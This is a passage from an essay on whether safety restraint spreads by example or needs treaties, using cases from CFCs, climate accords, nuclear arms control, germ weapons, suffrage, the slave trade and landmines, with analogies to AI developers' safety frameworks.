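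The prices known at the time do not support this for most other uses. In 1987 a team of experts from five countries estimated that chemical replacements for CFCs would cost three to five times as much to make. CFCs sold for $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram, so the replacements would have cost roughly $4 to $9. A refrigerator manufacturer that switched alone would have paid more than its competitors for no advantage its customers could see.

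The estimate was a poor guide to the total cost. Companies switched to the new fluorinated chemicals for only about 15% of uses. For the rest, they found different technologies, prevented leaks and recycled the gases, or stopped making inessential products. Many of these options were cheaper than the new chemicals, but companies had little reason to look for them while CFCs were cheap and legal. Once a treaty set a timetable, they knew that every competitor in member countries would soon need an alternative too.

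Some companies did start looking before the treaty. Andersen and colleagues describe managers who made the phase-out a priority from 1986, for moral as well as commercial reasons. Andersen and colleagues took part in the events, and one of them worked for the protocol's secretariat, so they may give both the managers and the protocol generous credit. The companies knew by then that regulation was likely, so it is hard to separate their voluntary efforts from their expectation of a treaty.

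Substitutes seem to have been necessary in both industries but not sufficient. Switzerland could not sustain its match ban without a good substitute. American match manufacturers and European spray manufacturers had good substitutes but did not use them at home until they had to. A substitute makes an agreement much easier to reach and keep, and an agreement gives companies a reason to use an existing substitute or find a better one.

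### Carbon: binding targets that countries could leave

Fossil fuels have been much harder to replace because nearly every industry uses them. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for developed countries, which were to cut their combined greenhouse gas emissions to about 5% below the 1990 level during 2008–2012. It set no targets for developing countries and had no trade limits like those in the Montreal Protocol.

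A few months earlier, the US Senate had voted 95–0 against any climate agreement that exempted developing countries from new commitments or would seriously harm the American economy. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. Over the next decade China, which had no target, overtook the United States as the largest emitter.

Canada did ratify, with a target of 6% below its 1990 level, but its emissions rose well above that. A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall plus 30% in the next period. The penalty was weak because a country could refuse a target for that period or leave the treaty. Canada announced its withdrawal in December 2011, and its government said that staying would have cost about C$14 billion in emission credits. Japan, Russia and New Zealand stayed in the treaty but took no targets for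 the second period.

Most countries that did not abandon their first Kyoto targets met them, though some bought credits abroad and the former communist countries benefited from the collapse of their heavy industry. But Kyoto also shows that legal force alone does not make a treaty effective. It was binding, unlike a company's safety framework, yet Canada gave up its target when keeping it became expensive, much as Anthropic later gave up its promise to pause.

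### Paris as organised copying

The Paris Agreement of 2015 abandoned common targets for a system called pledge and review. Each country decides its own contribution and submits a new one every five years, which should be more ambitious than the last. Countries must report their emissions and progress, and experts review the reports. All the members also assess their collective progress every five years. The agreement obliges countries to submit a pledge and to pursue policies aimed at achieving it, but sets no penalty for missing it.

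Paris is the hardest case to classify. Countries choose their own targets and are supposed to raise them after seeing what others have done, as in peer-to-peer copying. But a common body sets the timetable and format, collects the reports and organises the review. AI developers that copy one another's frameworks have no such support unless governments or an industry body provide it, so Paris is evidence of what copying can achieve with considerable help.

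Nearly every country participates in the Paris Agreement. When countries adopted it, projections of warming this century were about 3–3.5°C. The UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* projects 2.3–2.5°C if countries carry out their pledges in full. The agreement's goal is to keep warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C.

| | Projected warming this century | Change in emissions from 2019 to 2035 |
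|---|---|---|
| Current policies | 2.8°C | |
| All pledges carried out | 2.3–2.5°C | A fall of about 15% |
| Path to 2°C | 2°C | A fall of 35% |
| Path to 1.5°C | 1.5°C | A fall of 55% |

Even if countries kept every pledge, emissions would fall by less than half of what the 2°C path requires. Countries are also not on course to keep their pledges, which adds another 0.3–0.5°C of warming. By the end of September 2025, only 60 members, responsible for 63% of emissions, had submitted or announced a target for 2035. The UN attributed about 0.1°C of the latest improvement to changes in its methods, and expected the American withdrawal to cancel out another 0.1°C.

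It is unclear how much of the improvement since 2015 is due to the agreement. Solar panels, wind turbines and batteries became much cheaper over the same period, so countries would have installed many of them anyway. But the subsidies and targets of early movers such as Germany had helped to bring prices down. This is an important point in favour of unilateral action, because a country that makes a clean technology cheaper changes the incentives of every other country, including those that have promised nothing.

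The United States left the agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. Other countries did not follow in large numbers, unlike the members of the bankers' climate alliance. This may be partly because the agreement requires so little that a country with doubts about its pledge can miss it or submit a weak one instead of leaving.

Some governments have tried to protect their industries from competitors with weaker rules. Since January 2026 the EU has applied a carbon charge to imports of products such as steel, cement and fertiliser, intended to match what European producers pay for their emissions. Like the American match law, the charge can make competition fairer in a large home market. It does less for European companies that export to countries without a carbon price, which is the problem Swedish match manufacturers had.

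### What acting first achieved

The countries and companies that moved first provided evidence that negotiation could not have produced. Denmark showed that a country could give up white phosphorus and so avoid the disease it caused. American spray manufacturers showed that customers would buy CFC-free products, which made it harder for European manufacturers to claim that such products were impossible. Safety frameworks can provide similar evidence for AI. If one developer secures its model weights or admits outside evaluators without great harm to its business, others can no longer credibly say that it cannot be done.

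Acting first also created allies for stronger rules. Companies restricted at home, such as Belgian match manufacturers and American CFC producers, wanted their foreign competitors to face the same restrictions. Similarly, an AI developer already burdened by a strict framework has a commercial reason to want the same rules for its rivals, including foreign ones.

The countries that acted first could not close other countries' markets to those that refused, pay poorer countries to switch, or commit everyone to a timetable that became stricter. The Montreal Protocol did all three. The Bern Convention did only the first, which may be why the last large exporters took so long to join. The Kyoto Protocol did not protect its members from competitors outside it, and the Paris Agreement lets each country decide how much to pledge and whether to keep its pledge. These differences fit the results better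 than whether a treaty was legally binding.

How these cases apply to AI depends on the safeguard. A developer that tests for dangerous capabilities or tightens its security can still sell its model, just as match manufacturers could still sell matches. The cost of adopting these safeguards may be low enough for a national law or a modest agreement to spread them. A developer that pauses has no substitute product to sell, so a pause is more like leaving coal in the ground than replacing the CFCs in spray cans.

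## Copied restraint between military rivals: nuclear tests, arsenals and germ weapons

The United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons for almost three years without a treaty. In 1991 their presidents promised, eight days apart, to give up thousands of warheads. They did this even though military rivals have more reason than match manufacturers to wait for each other, since a state that gives up a weapon alone risks defeat in war rather than lost sales.

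### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

Between 1953 and 1958, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tested 231 nuclear weapons in the atmosphere (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). Fallout from an American test in 1954 sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and people in many countries began to demand an end to testing. The Soviet Union wanted an immediate ban. The Western governments refused one without inspections because they feared the Soviet Union would test in secret.

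The three powers eventually stopped testing through separate announcements. The Soviet Union went first, on 31 March 1958, but said it would be free to resume if the others continued, which they did. That summer, experts from both blocs agreed that a network of about 170 land stations could detect all but the smallest tests in the atmosphere and most larger ones underground. President Eisenhower then offered to stop for a year from 31 October if the Soviet Union did the same. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, declared his country released from its earlier pledge, and it tested again until 3 November. After that, all three countries stopped.

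The United States and the Soviet Union had never agreed on the terms of their pause in nuclear testing. The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space* describes a series of public statements with different caveats. In December 1959 Eisenhower announced that the United States no longer considered itself bound, though it would give notice before testing. The Soviet government said it would not resume testing unless the Western powers did. France, a Western power that had made no promise to stop testing, carried out its first test in February 1960 and three more by the end of April 1961. In May 1961 the Soviet government warned that further French tests might compel it to resume.

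France held no more tests that summer, and neither the United States nor Britain had resumed. The Soviet Union nevertheless began testing again on 1 September 1961. Khrushchev was under pressure from his military, and the two sides were in a crisis over Berlin. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a Soviet negotiator later said the Soviet Union had also resumed because the United States was ahead in weapons development and the Soviet Union could not let it keep that advantage. A moratorium preserves the lead of whichever country is ahead, so the country that is behind has more reason to end it.

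The Soviet Union carried out more than 40 tests in two months. President Kennedy said in an address published as the White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962) that the Soviets had secretly prepared for many months while still negotiating. The United States resumed underground testing within two weeks of the first Soviet test, but did not test in the atmosphere until 25 April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet Union. Better instruments for detecting explosions would not have prevented this delay, because the Soviet Union gained its advantage by preparing before the first explosion.

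Kennedy had considered keeping American laboratories ready to resume testing at any moment, but rejected the idea because top scientists would not keep working on an experiment that might never take place. He promised "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". The nuclear powers carried out 178 tests in 1962, a record. Copied restraint had stopped the testing for almost three years, but its collapse made the American government less willing to trust another informal promise.

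### A ban on tests that others could detect

Negotiators spent years arguing about how many inspections a treaty should allow. The United States at first wanted about 20 a year on Soviet territory and later considered five or six. The Soviet Union offered two or three, and sometimes none. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered that his country was "in a relatively weak position". American officials also relied on new data that exaggerated how hard it was to tell underground tests from earthquakes.

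The solution was to leave out underground tests. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 (also called the Limited Test Ban Treaty) prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side believed its own equipment could detect a violation. The Soviet Union had rejected such a treaty, but Khrushchev accepted the idea in July 1963, and negotiators finished the text in ten days. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed it on 5 August, and it entered into force on 10 October.

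No international inspector enforced the treaty. Like copying, it depended on each government watching the others, but it gave them a common definition of a forbidden test and had no expiry date. A party could leave if extraordinary events threatened its interests, but it had to give three months' notice. The treaty's limited scope made it easier to accept. Kennedy won his military's support by promising an extensive programme of underground tests. *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003) concludes that the treaty did not hold back American or Soviet weapons development.

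The treaty also did not stop France and China, which had not signed it, from testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. Even its members did not always challenge apparent breaches. Underground explosions sometimes released radioactive material that crossed borders, and the National Security Archive (2013) found that the two superpowers avoided publicly criticizing each other over these leaks. Governments must detect a breach before they can respond to it, but they may still choose to ignore it.

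Today's restraint on nuclear testing is closer to pure copying. A comprehensive ban adopted in 1996 has never entered into force, because nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so. The United States and China never ratified it, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. But WTOP News' *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026) reports fewer than a dozen tests since 1996, six of them by North Korea, compared with more than 2,000 before. The head of the treaty's organisation says its worldwide monitoring system can detect even a relatively small nuclear explosion.

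That restraint is now under strain. In late 2025 President Trump accused Russia and China of secret tests, which both deny, and said he had ordered American testing "on an equal basis". Russia replied that it would resume only if the United States did so first. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief warning that new tests could set off reciprocal ones. The monitoring system makes a large test very hard to hide, but a government can still act on an accusation, whether or not it is true. As in the false-alarm example, a mistaken belief that a rival has cheated can end restraint.

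### Osgood's graduated steps

The American psychologist Charles Osgood thought that rivals could reduce tension without trusting each other first. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), he proposed that one side announce a series of conciliatory steps, invite the other to respond, and carry out each step on schedule even if the other side has promised nothing in return. The steps should be easy to check and too small to endanger the first country's ability to retaliate. If the rival responds in kind, the next steps can be larger. If the rival takes advantage, the first country should resist that particular act and keep the offer open.

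Osgood called this method GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction. It addresses the main difficulty in an assurance game, that the first to act may be left acting alone. In the earlier example of five developers, a developer that adopted a safeguard alone lost 6. If it could adopt the safeguard in ten equal steps, it would risk only 0.6 on the first before finding out whether anyone followed. Taking small steps doesn't help when rivals prefer to free ride, and some measures can't be divided.

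The sociologist Amitai Etzioni argued in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967) that events in 1963 followed Osgood's pattern. On 10 June Kennedy promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Khrushchev praised the speech, and the two governments agreed on the partial ban within seven weeks. But the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments the previous October, and the United States had finished a long series of atmospheric tests in November. Kennedy therefore gave up little at the time by making the promise, and the governments might have reached an agreement without it.

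### Bush and Gorbachev in 1991

The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives are the best evidence that military rivals can copy each other's restraint on a large scale. They mainly concerned tactical nuclear weapons, which have shorter ranges and are meant for use on or near a battlefield. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would give up many of these weapons and asked the Soviet Union to do the same. Mikhail Gorbachev responded on 5 October.

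| | Bush, 27 September | Gorbachev, 5 October |
|---|---|---|
| Ground-launched tactical weapons | Destroy all artillery shells and short-range missile warheads | Destroy artillery shells, tactical missile warheads and nuclear mines |
| Tactical weapons at sea | Remove them from surface ships and attack submarines, then destroy some and store the rest | Do much the same |
| Long-range bombers | Take them off alert | Take them off alert |
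| Further proposals | An agreement to eliminate land-based missiles with several warheads | A verifiable treaty on tactical weapons, and a one-year halt to Soviet nuclear tests |

Russian President Boris Yeltsin repeated Gorbachev's promises in January 1992, after the Soviet Union broke up, and deepened the cut in air-launched weapons. Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, also credit Bush's announcement with a cut of about two thirds in American gravity bombs. Bush's speech had promised to keep an air-delivered nuclear force in Europe, and NATO announced reductions in the bombs there in October 1991.

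The withdrawals were quick. By May 1992 the former Soviet tactical weapons outside Russia had been moved there, and in July Bush announced that the American ground- and sea-launched weapons had returned to the United States. By contrast, START, the treaty on long-range weapons that the two countries signed in July 1991, took nine years to negotiate. Destroying the withdrawn warheads took longer than moving them. The United States finished in 2003, five years late, and Russia probably finished a few years after that. Sokov and Potter estimate that the two countries cut at least 25,000 tactical weapons, more than any treaty had achieved.

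### What nobody could check

The initiatives had no inspections and no agreed starting figures. In 2004 Russia said it had cut its tactical arsenal by 75%, but it never said how many weapons it had started with, so a rival could not work out how many were left. Sokov and Potter cite an unofficial starting estimate of almost 22,000, which would leave about 5,500. If Russia had started with 15,000, the same cut would leave 3,750.

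The two governments also disagreed about what they had promised. Both had said they would move some weapons to "central storage". The United States took this to mean places far from the ships and aircraft that could carry the weapons. Russia took it to mean any store run by the defence ministry's nuclear department, including stores on naval bases. In 2007 the department's head said Russia could put the weapons back on its ships if necessary. Each side could therefore believe it was keeping its word while the other was not.

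Later in 2004 Russia declared that it was no longer bound by the initiatives, which it called a gesture of goodwill. But it seems to have continued destroying warheads, and in 2018 it said that the initiatives remained fully relevant. This suggests that the number of warheads Russia destroyed depended more on how many it no longer wanted than on its promise.

### Why copying worked in 1991

Both governments had their own reasons to remove these weapons. The Cold War was ending, so American forces had less need for nuclear weapons overseas. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had proposed giving up all tactical nuclear weapons at sea, which was more than Bush announced. Both governments feared losing control of Soviet warheads as the country broke up, and an armed opposition movement in Azerbaijan had already tried to seize some. Gorbachev also wanted to save money and strengthen his standing with Bush.

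Only two governments had to act, and small teams in each could decide quickly without asking a legislature. Each also kept thousands of long-range nuclear weapons, so the United States could still have deterred an attack if the Soviet Union had ignored Bush's offer. *Following START*, a study in the journal *Foreign Policy Analysis*, argues that the United States still took significant risks by acting first. Its first step was large, but it met one of Osgood's conditions because it left the United States able to retaliate.

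Later presidents could not repeat this success. In 2001 George W. Bush proposed cutting the American arsenal by two thirds without a formal agreement. Vladimir Putin agreed to match the cut but wanted a treaty, and they signed a very short one in 2002. In 2013 Barack Obama suggested that both countries lower their limit on deployed long-range warheads by about a third through a joint declaration. Russia refused unless the talks also covered missile defence and long-range conventional weapons. The two governments could still have made informal cuts, but they no longer wanted the same reductions.

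The initiatives are therefore weaker evidence for the third premise than their size suggests. That premise concerns a party that gives up a lot to keep its promise while its rivals go ahead. In 1991, keeping the promises meant giving up relatively little, and the rival responded within eight days.

### Germ weapons and a treaty without inspectors

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited American research to defence. Three months later he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living organisms produce. His advisers considered germ weapons slow and unpredictable, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. They also worried that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The United States had destroyed its stockpile by 1973.

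Nixon's decision helped produce the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union had wanted to ban biological and chemical weapons together, but in 1971 it accepted a separate ban on biological ones. The convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It bans members from developing, producing or stockpiling these weapons, but it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of breaking the ban can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

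The Soviet Union joined the convention but secretly expanded its programme. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that developed germ weapons under cover of medical research. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders could not prove otherwise for more than a decade. A senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, revealed much of the programme when he defected to Britain in 1989, and Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

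The convention was a binding international agreement, but it failed the way an unverified promise can. Few buildings or materials are useful only for germ weapons, and a vaccine laboratory can hide weapons work. Secrecy also made honest restraint hard to recognise. The United States had kept its promise, but Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, said that he and his colleagues had believed it was hiding a programme of its own.

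The convention still strengthened a widespread belief that germ weapons are illegitimate, and most of its members have probably obeyed it. But governments have never agreed on a system of inspections. The United States rejected a draft in 2001, partly because it doubted that inspections would catch cheaters and feared they would expose commercial secrets.

### Four points of comparison

| | Parties | Visibility of a breach | Military value of what they gave up | Speed of reversal |
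|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium | Three, with France outside | High for large explosions, low for preparations | High | Fast for a country that had prepared in secret, slow for its rival |
| Partial Test Ban | Three at first, later more than 120, with France and China outside | High | Limited, because members could test underground | Three months' notice to leave |
| Presidential Nuclear Initiatives | Two | Low | Low by 1991 | Fast for stored weapons, slow for destroyed ones |
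| Biological Weapons Convention | Almost all countries | Very low | Low for the United States, apparently high for the Soviet Union | The Soviet Union never stopped |

The ease of detecting breaches and the military value of what was given up explain the results better than the number of parties does. The moratorium had only three parties and still collapsed. The partial ban lasted because its members could detect breaches and had given up relatively little. The initiatives lasted even though breaches were hard to detect, because neither government badly wanted the weapons. The Soviet Union valued germ weapons and could hide them, and neither the American example nor the treaty restrained it from pursuing them.

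### How closely AI fits these cases

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) uses similar criteria to judge whether governments could restrict military AI. Scharre and Lamberth argue that arms control is more likely to succeed when a weapon seems horrifying compared with its military value, when few countries have to take part, and when those countries can define and verify what they are banning. AI does poorly on several of these criteria. They think a complete ban is infeasible because AI is a general-purpose technology with many military uses, but that countries could agree on narrower limits.

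How easily a government can check a rival's AI depends on what it is checking. Scharre and Lamberth point out that a military system's capabilities depend on its software, which a rival cannot see from outside and which its owner can change. Germ weapons pose a similar difficulty. But training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, concludes that governments could reduce the foreseeable problems of checking such training to a level they have already managed with nuclear weapons. They would first have to develop secure ways of inspecting chips without revealing the owner's secrets, and start building a verification system before they needed it.

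Published comparisons are less informative about how quickly a developer could reverse its restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of competing companies, a developer can build a lead before its rival notices, much as the Soviet Union did in 1961. No one knows how large a lead a real developer could build in secret.

Two differences give good reason to distrust the whole analogy. The arms control cases involved governments with spies, satellites and detection equipment. AI companies have none of these, but some governments that do, such as those of the United States and China, have begun to discuss AI with one another. Presidents could also give up tactical weapons and still rely on a huge arsenal, whereas a frontier developer that stops training better models gives up the products it expects to sell next.

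Katja Grace (2023) makes a different objection in *AI Is Not an Arms Race*. A country can gain by getting ahead in an ordinary arms race, but in AI the winner may be the AI itself. Rushing could then be a mistake even for a developer whose rivals refuse to slow down, so restraint would need less trust than it did between Washington and Moscow. That only helps if developers believe the danger is that great. The Soviet leaders who resumed testing in 1961 knew that nuclear war could destroy their country, but they still thought falling behind was the greater risk.

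## Transnational movements: what spread without a treaty and what did not

The Bern conference on poisonous matches took place because an association of labour reformers had pressed governments to hold it. Movements like this one work in several countries at once and can either persuade governments one at a time, hoping each example encourages the next, or demand a treaty. Their record helps show which kinds of restraint can spread by example alone.

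### Two accounts of how campaigns cross borders

Political scientists call a shared standard of proper behaviour a norm. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) stress that norms differ from other rules because people believe they ought to follow them. The paper describes a norm's life cycle in three stages: emergence, cascade and internalisation.

A norm emerges when committed advocates persuade a few governments to adopt it, usually for domestic reasons. It reaches a tipping point once a critical mass of states, rarely fewer than a third, has adopted it, much as in Granovetter's model of crowds. In the cascade that follows, governments adopt the norm under international pressure, even if nobody at home is asking for it. Finally, following the norm becomes a habit that people hardly notice. Besides enough adopters, a norm needs the "critical" states,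 those without which it can't achieve its purpose.

A norm can exist before it changes anyone's behaviour. Finnemore and Sikkink look for evidence of norms in the reasons governments give for their actions. When the United States explained why it had to keep using landmines in South Korea, it showed that it recognised a norm against them, because otherwise it would have had no need to justify itself. Anthropic's long justification for dropping its promise to pause is likewise evidence that AI developers recognise a norm against going ahead without safeguards, though not that they obey it.

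Looking at reasons also helps avoid circular arguments. In *Finnemore and Sikkink*, a set of reading notes on adambrown.info, a scholar objects that the theory sometimes infers a norm from a practice, such as slavery, and then uses the norm to explain the practice.

The other account is about leverage. *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), by Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink, describes how a group whose own government will not listen can take its evidence to allies abroad, who persuade a foreign government or an international body to put pressure on the group's government. Keck and Sikkink called this the boomerang pattern. Under Argentina's military dictatorship, for example, human rights groups sent reports of disappearances to allies in the United States, and the US government cut military aid and held up a loan. The dictatorship then agreed to let in investigators from the Organization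 of American States. Disappearances were much rarer by 1979, though partly because the regime had already killed so many of its opponents.

The boomerang strategy works only when a foreign power has something it can withhold. Keck and Sikkink also found that campaigns did best when they concerned either the denial of equal legal rights or bodily harm to vulnerable people, with a short chain of causes between the harm and whoever was responsible.

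### Votes for women

Women's suffrage is the best example of a norm that spread worldwide mainly without a treaty. New Zealand let women vote in national elections in 1893, Australia in 1902 (though it excluded most Aboriginal people) and Finland in 1906. Campaigners founded an international alliance in 1904 to share tactics and encouragement. About 20 countries had followed New Zealand's example by 1930, and more than 40 others did so in the next two decades.

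Ramirez, Soysal and Shanahan (1997), in *The Changing Logic of Political Citizenship*, analysed when women won the vote in 133 countries between 1890 and 1990. They found that national politics and organisations mattered less over the twentieth century, while a country's international links mattered more. The life cycle predicts this shift. Many of the later adopters were former colonies that gave the vote to men and women together at independence, when a constitution that excluded women would already have looked out of date.

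The political scientist Dawn Langan Teele gives more weight to elections. In many countries women won the vote gradually, and politicians in close contests supported reform if they thought women would vote for their party. Suffrage organisations gave these politicians information about the new voters and a possible way to mobilise them. The two explanations are compatible, since Finnemore and Sikkink also expect early adopters to act for domestic reasons. But Teele's explanation means that a country that acted after its neighbour was not necessarily copying it.

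Women's suffrage did not always spread voluntarily. Japanese women gained the vote in 1945 under American occupation. In the Americas, an intergovernmental commission had been pressing for women's political rights since 1928. The UN opened a convention on these rights for signature in 1953, but by then women could vote in most independent countries.

Women's suffrage could spread largely by example because a country that let women vote lost no trade or military strength to a neighbour that didn't. The countries that went first showed that fears like Lord Curzon's were groundless. Curzon, who led the British campaign against women's suffrage, argued that women voters would lower Britain's standing with foreign powers. Those who did stand to lose were domestic, such as politicians who expected women to vote against them, and no treaty with other countries would have compensated them.

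AI safeguards that pay for themselves are in a similar position to women's suffrage, as is publishing test results once customers expect it. But suffrage spread slowly even in these favourable conditions. French women first voted in 1945, and Swiss women could not vote in national elections until 1971, 78 years after New Zealand's reform. AI developers that met in 2024 to discuss dangerous capabilities were already testing for them by 2026.

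### The slave trade after the national bans

Judged by laws alone, abolition of the Atlantic slave trade spread well in the early nineteenth century. Denmark's ban took effect in 1803. Britain passed its own in 1807, after a large popular movement had campaigned for twenty years with petitions and a boycott of sugar grown by slaves. The United States followed in 1808, and by 1831 the Netherlands, France, Spain, Portugal and Brazil had all restricted or banned the trade.

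Yet slave ships carried about three million more Africans across the Atlantic after 1807. Planters in Cuba and Brazil still wanted workers, and when British and American merchants withdrew, others took over the business. Some bans also existed mainly on paper. The one Brazil passed in 1831 under British pressure is a clear case of this decoupling of law from practice, and Brazilians still describe something done only for show as being "for the English to see".

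Britain also bore a cost that its rivals avoided. Its Caribbean colonies could no longer import slaves, but Cuba and Brazil still could, and they took over much of the world's sugar market. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape's *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999) estimates that the campaign against the slave trade cost Britain about 1.8% of its national income a year for sixty years, and that Britain lost some 5,000 lives. The financial estimate includes lost business and higher sugar prices as well as naval patrols. For comparison, NATO for many years asked its members to spend 2% of national income on defence.

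This is strong evidence that a state can restrain itself at great expense while its rivals do not, as the third premise requires. Kaufmann and Pape traced Britain's persistence to domestic politics. Many abolitionists were religious dissenters who wanted above all to cleanse their own society of sin, and governments needed their votes in Parliament. Britain was also the world's leading naval power, so it could afford the loss better than most.

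But Britain's restraint did not end the slave trade. The Royal Navy had kept a squadron off West Africa since 1808, but it needed a legal right to stop foreign ships. In 1817 a British court ruled that the navy could not search a French slaver in peacetime without a treaty, so Britain negotiated treaties with one country after another. It paid Portugal £300,000 and Spain £400,000 in connection with their treaties, and set up joint courts to decide the fate of captured ships. The early treaties usually allowed the navy to seize a ship only if it had slaves on board, so captains could avoid seizure by waiting to load slaves until the patrol had gone. Later treaties let the navy seize ships that carried slaving equipment, such as shackles and extra water casks.

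Slave traders moved to whichever flag still exempted them from British searches. The United States refused to let Britain search its ships, so many traders flew the American flag until an Anglo-American treaty closed that gap in 1862. Where Britain could not get the treaty it wanted, it used force. Parliament authorised the navy to seize Brazilian slave ships in 1845, and in 1850 British warships attacked slave ships in Brazilian harbours. Brazil passed a much stricter law against the trade that September. The number of slaves landed there fell from more than 50,000 in 1849 to about 3,000 in 1851.

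Historians disagree about how much of this fall the navy caused, because Brazil's leaders also feared slave revolts and disease. But the timing is hard to explain without the naval action. The last large market, Cuba, closed in the 1860s, after the American treaty and tighter Spanish enforcement.

British policy sometimes encouraged the slave trade. From 1846 Parliament phased out the higher duties on foreign sugar, which made it more profitable for Cuba and Brazil to buy slaves. The Bern Convention, by contrast, later closed its members' markets to the banned white phosphorus matches.

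The abolitionists seem to have understood early that a national ban on the slave trade was not enough. When Britain made peace with France in 1814 on terms that let the French slave trade continue for five years, hundreds of thousands of people signed petitions in protest. The movement succeeded in getting governments to agree that the trade was wrong, and the Congress of Vienna condemned it the following February. But the declaration had no means of enforcement, and it took another half-century to stop the slave ships.

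### The socialist parties in August 1914

The Second International, founded in 1889, was a federation of socialist and labour parties that tried to prevent war without waiting for governments. At its 1907 congress in Stuttgart, the parties promised to do everything they could to prevent a war and, if they failed, to work to end it quickly. They repeated the pledge at Basel in 1912. The federation represented millions of voters. Its German member, the Social Democratic Party, won about a third of the vote that year and became the largest party in the national parliament.

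The pledge left each party to choose its own means. Some French and British socialists wanted every party to commit to a general strike, but the Germans refused. One objection was that a strike would be most effective where workers were best organised, so it would help an enemy with a weak labour movement defeat a country with a strong one. German socialists were thinking of Russia. Frontier developers make much the same argument today when they say a pause by the most careful company would benefit the least careful. The parties put off the question of a strike to their next congress, planned for August 1914.

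War broke out before the congress could meet. The International's bureau, a small office in Brussels that could call meetings but not give orders, met on 29 July and brought the congress forward to 9 August. Jean Jaurès, the French socialist leader who had done most to promote joint action, was assassinated on 31 July. The next day a German envoy reached Paris to discuss a common position with the French party, but neither side could say for certain what it would do. On 4 August socialists in both parliaments voted to fund the war.

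The German members of parliament had debated the decision in private the day before, and 14 of 92 opposed it, but party discipline led them all to vote together in public. Nobody had similar power to make the party keep the pledge. Some parties did keep it. Socialist members of the Serbian and Russian parliaments refused to support the war, and Italy's socialists opposed joining it.

This can be read as an assurance game that went wrong. A party that opposed the war alone would have exposed its country to invasion, and no party could be sure in time that the others would oppose it too. A binding commitment to strike together might have helped. But many socialists, like their voters, sincerely believed that their country was defending itself, and no rule agreed in Brussels would have changed that. The International may have lacked a common view of the danger as much as a common authority.

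### Landmines

Anti-personnel mines kill and maim civilians for decades after a war ends. In 1992 six organisations, including Human Rights Watch and Handicap International, founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. The United States suspended its exports of the mines that year, and other countries soon announced moratoria. In March 1995 Belgium became the first country to ban them outright. The early spread of these restrictions therefore looked like countries copying one another, driven by campaigners who used each success to lobby the next government.

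Official negotiations were less productive. Governments met in Vienna in autumn 1995 to strengthen a UN convention that already restricted mines. They worked by consensus, so any one government could block a ban, and the talks ended without agreement. The rules they agreed on in May 1996 still allowed armies to use mines if, for example, they fenced and marked the minefields or used mines that would destroy themselves.

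That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within 14 months to sign a complete ban. Countries that wanted the ban negotiated it outside the UN talks, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority. The United States asked for an exception for Korea and left the negotiations when it was refused. France and Britain, both of which had produced mines, supported the ban in 1997 and probably led others to do the same. In December, 122 countries signed.

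Unlike the moratoria, the treaty defined the banned weapon and gave members four years to destroy their stockpiles and ten to clear their minefields. They have since destroyed more than 55 million mines. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosives left behind by war fell by more than half between 1999 and 2013, before new wars pushed them up again. The treaty has also influenced some countries that never joined. Official exports of anti-personnel mines almost stopped, and the United States hardly used the mines for many years.

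However, the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan were among the countries that stayed out of the Mine Ban Treaty. Most members gave up little of military importance by joining, because they had no powerful enemy on their border. For several of them, that changed when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Russian forces laid mines there on a vast scale without violating the treaty, since Russia had never joined it.

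Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in the summer of 2025 that they would leave the Mine Ban Treaty. Withdrawal requires six months' notice, so the three Baltic states left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. Finland and Poland had been among the last European countries to join, in 2012. Ukraine said it was suspending its membership, although the treaty has no provision for suspension and a country at war cannot complete a withdrawal until the war ends.

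The withdrawals resemble the American banks' exit from their climate alliance, but the governments had a more serious reason for leaving. They also resemble the use of a competitor clause, since governments gave up a safeguard because a rival didn't have it. A treaty that excludes the most dangerous party is therefore not much safer than copying when that party becomes a threat. The treaty did slow withdrawal, since a government had to announce its decision, usually win a vote in parliament and wait six months, whereas a company can replace its safety framework in a day. Most members have also stayed, including Norway, which borders Russia.

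### What the AI campaigns of 2026 ask for

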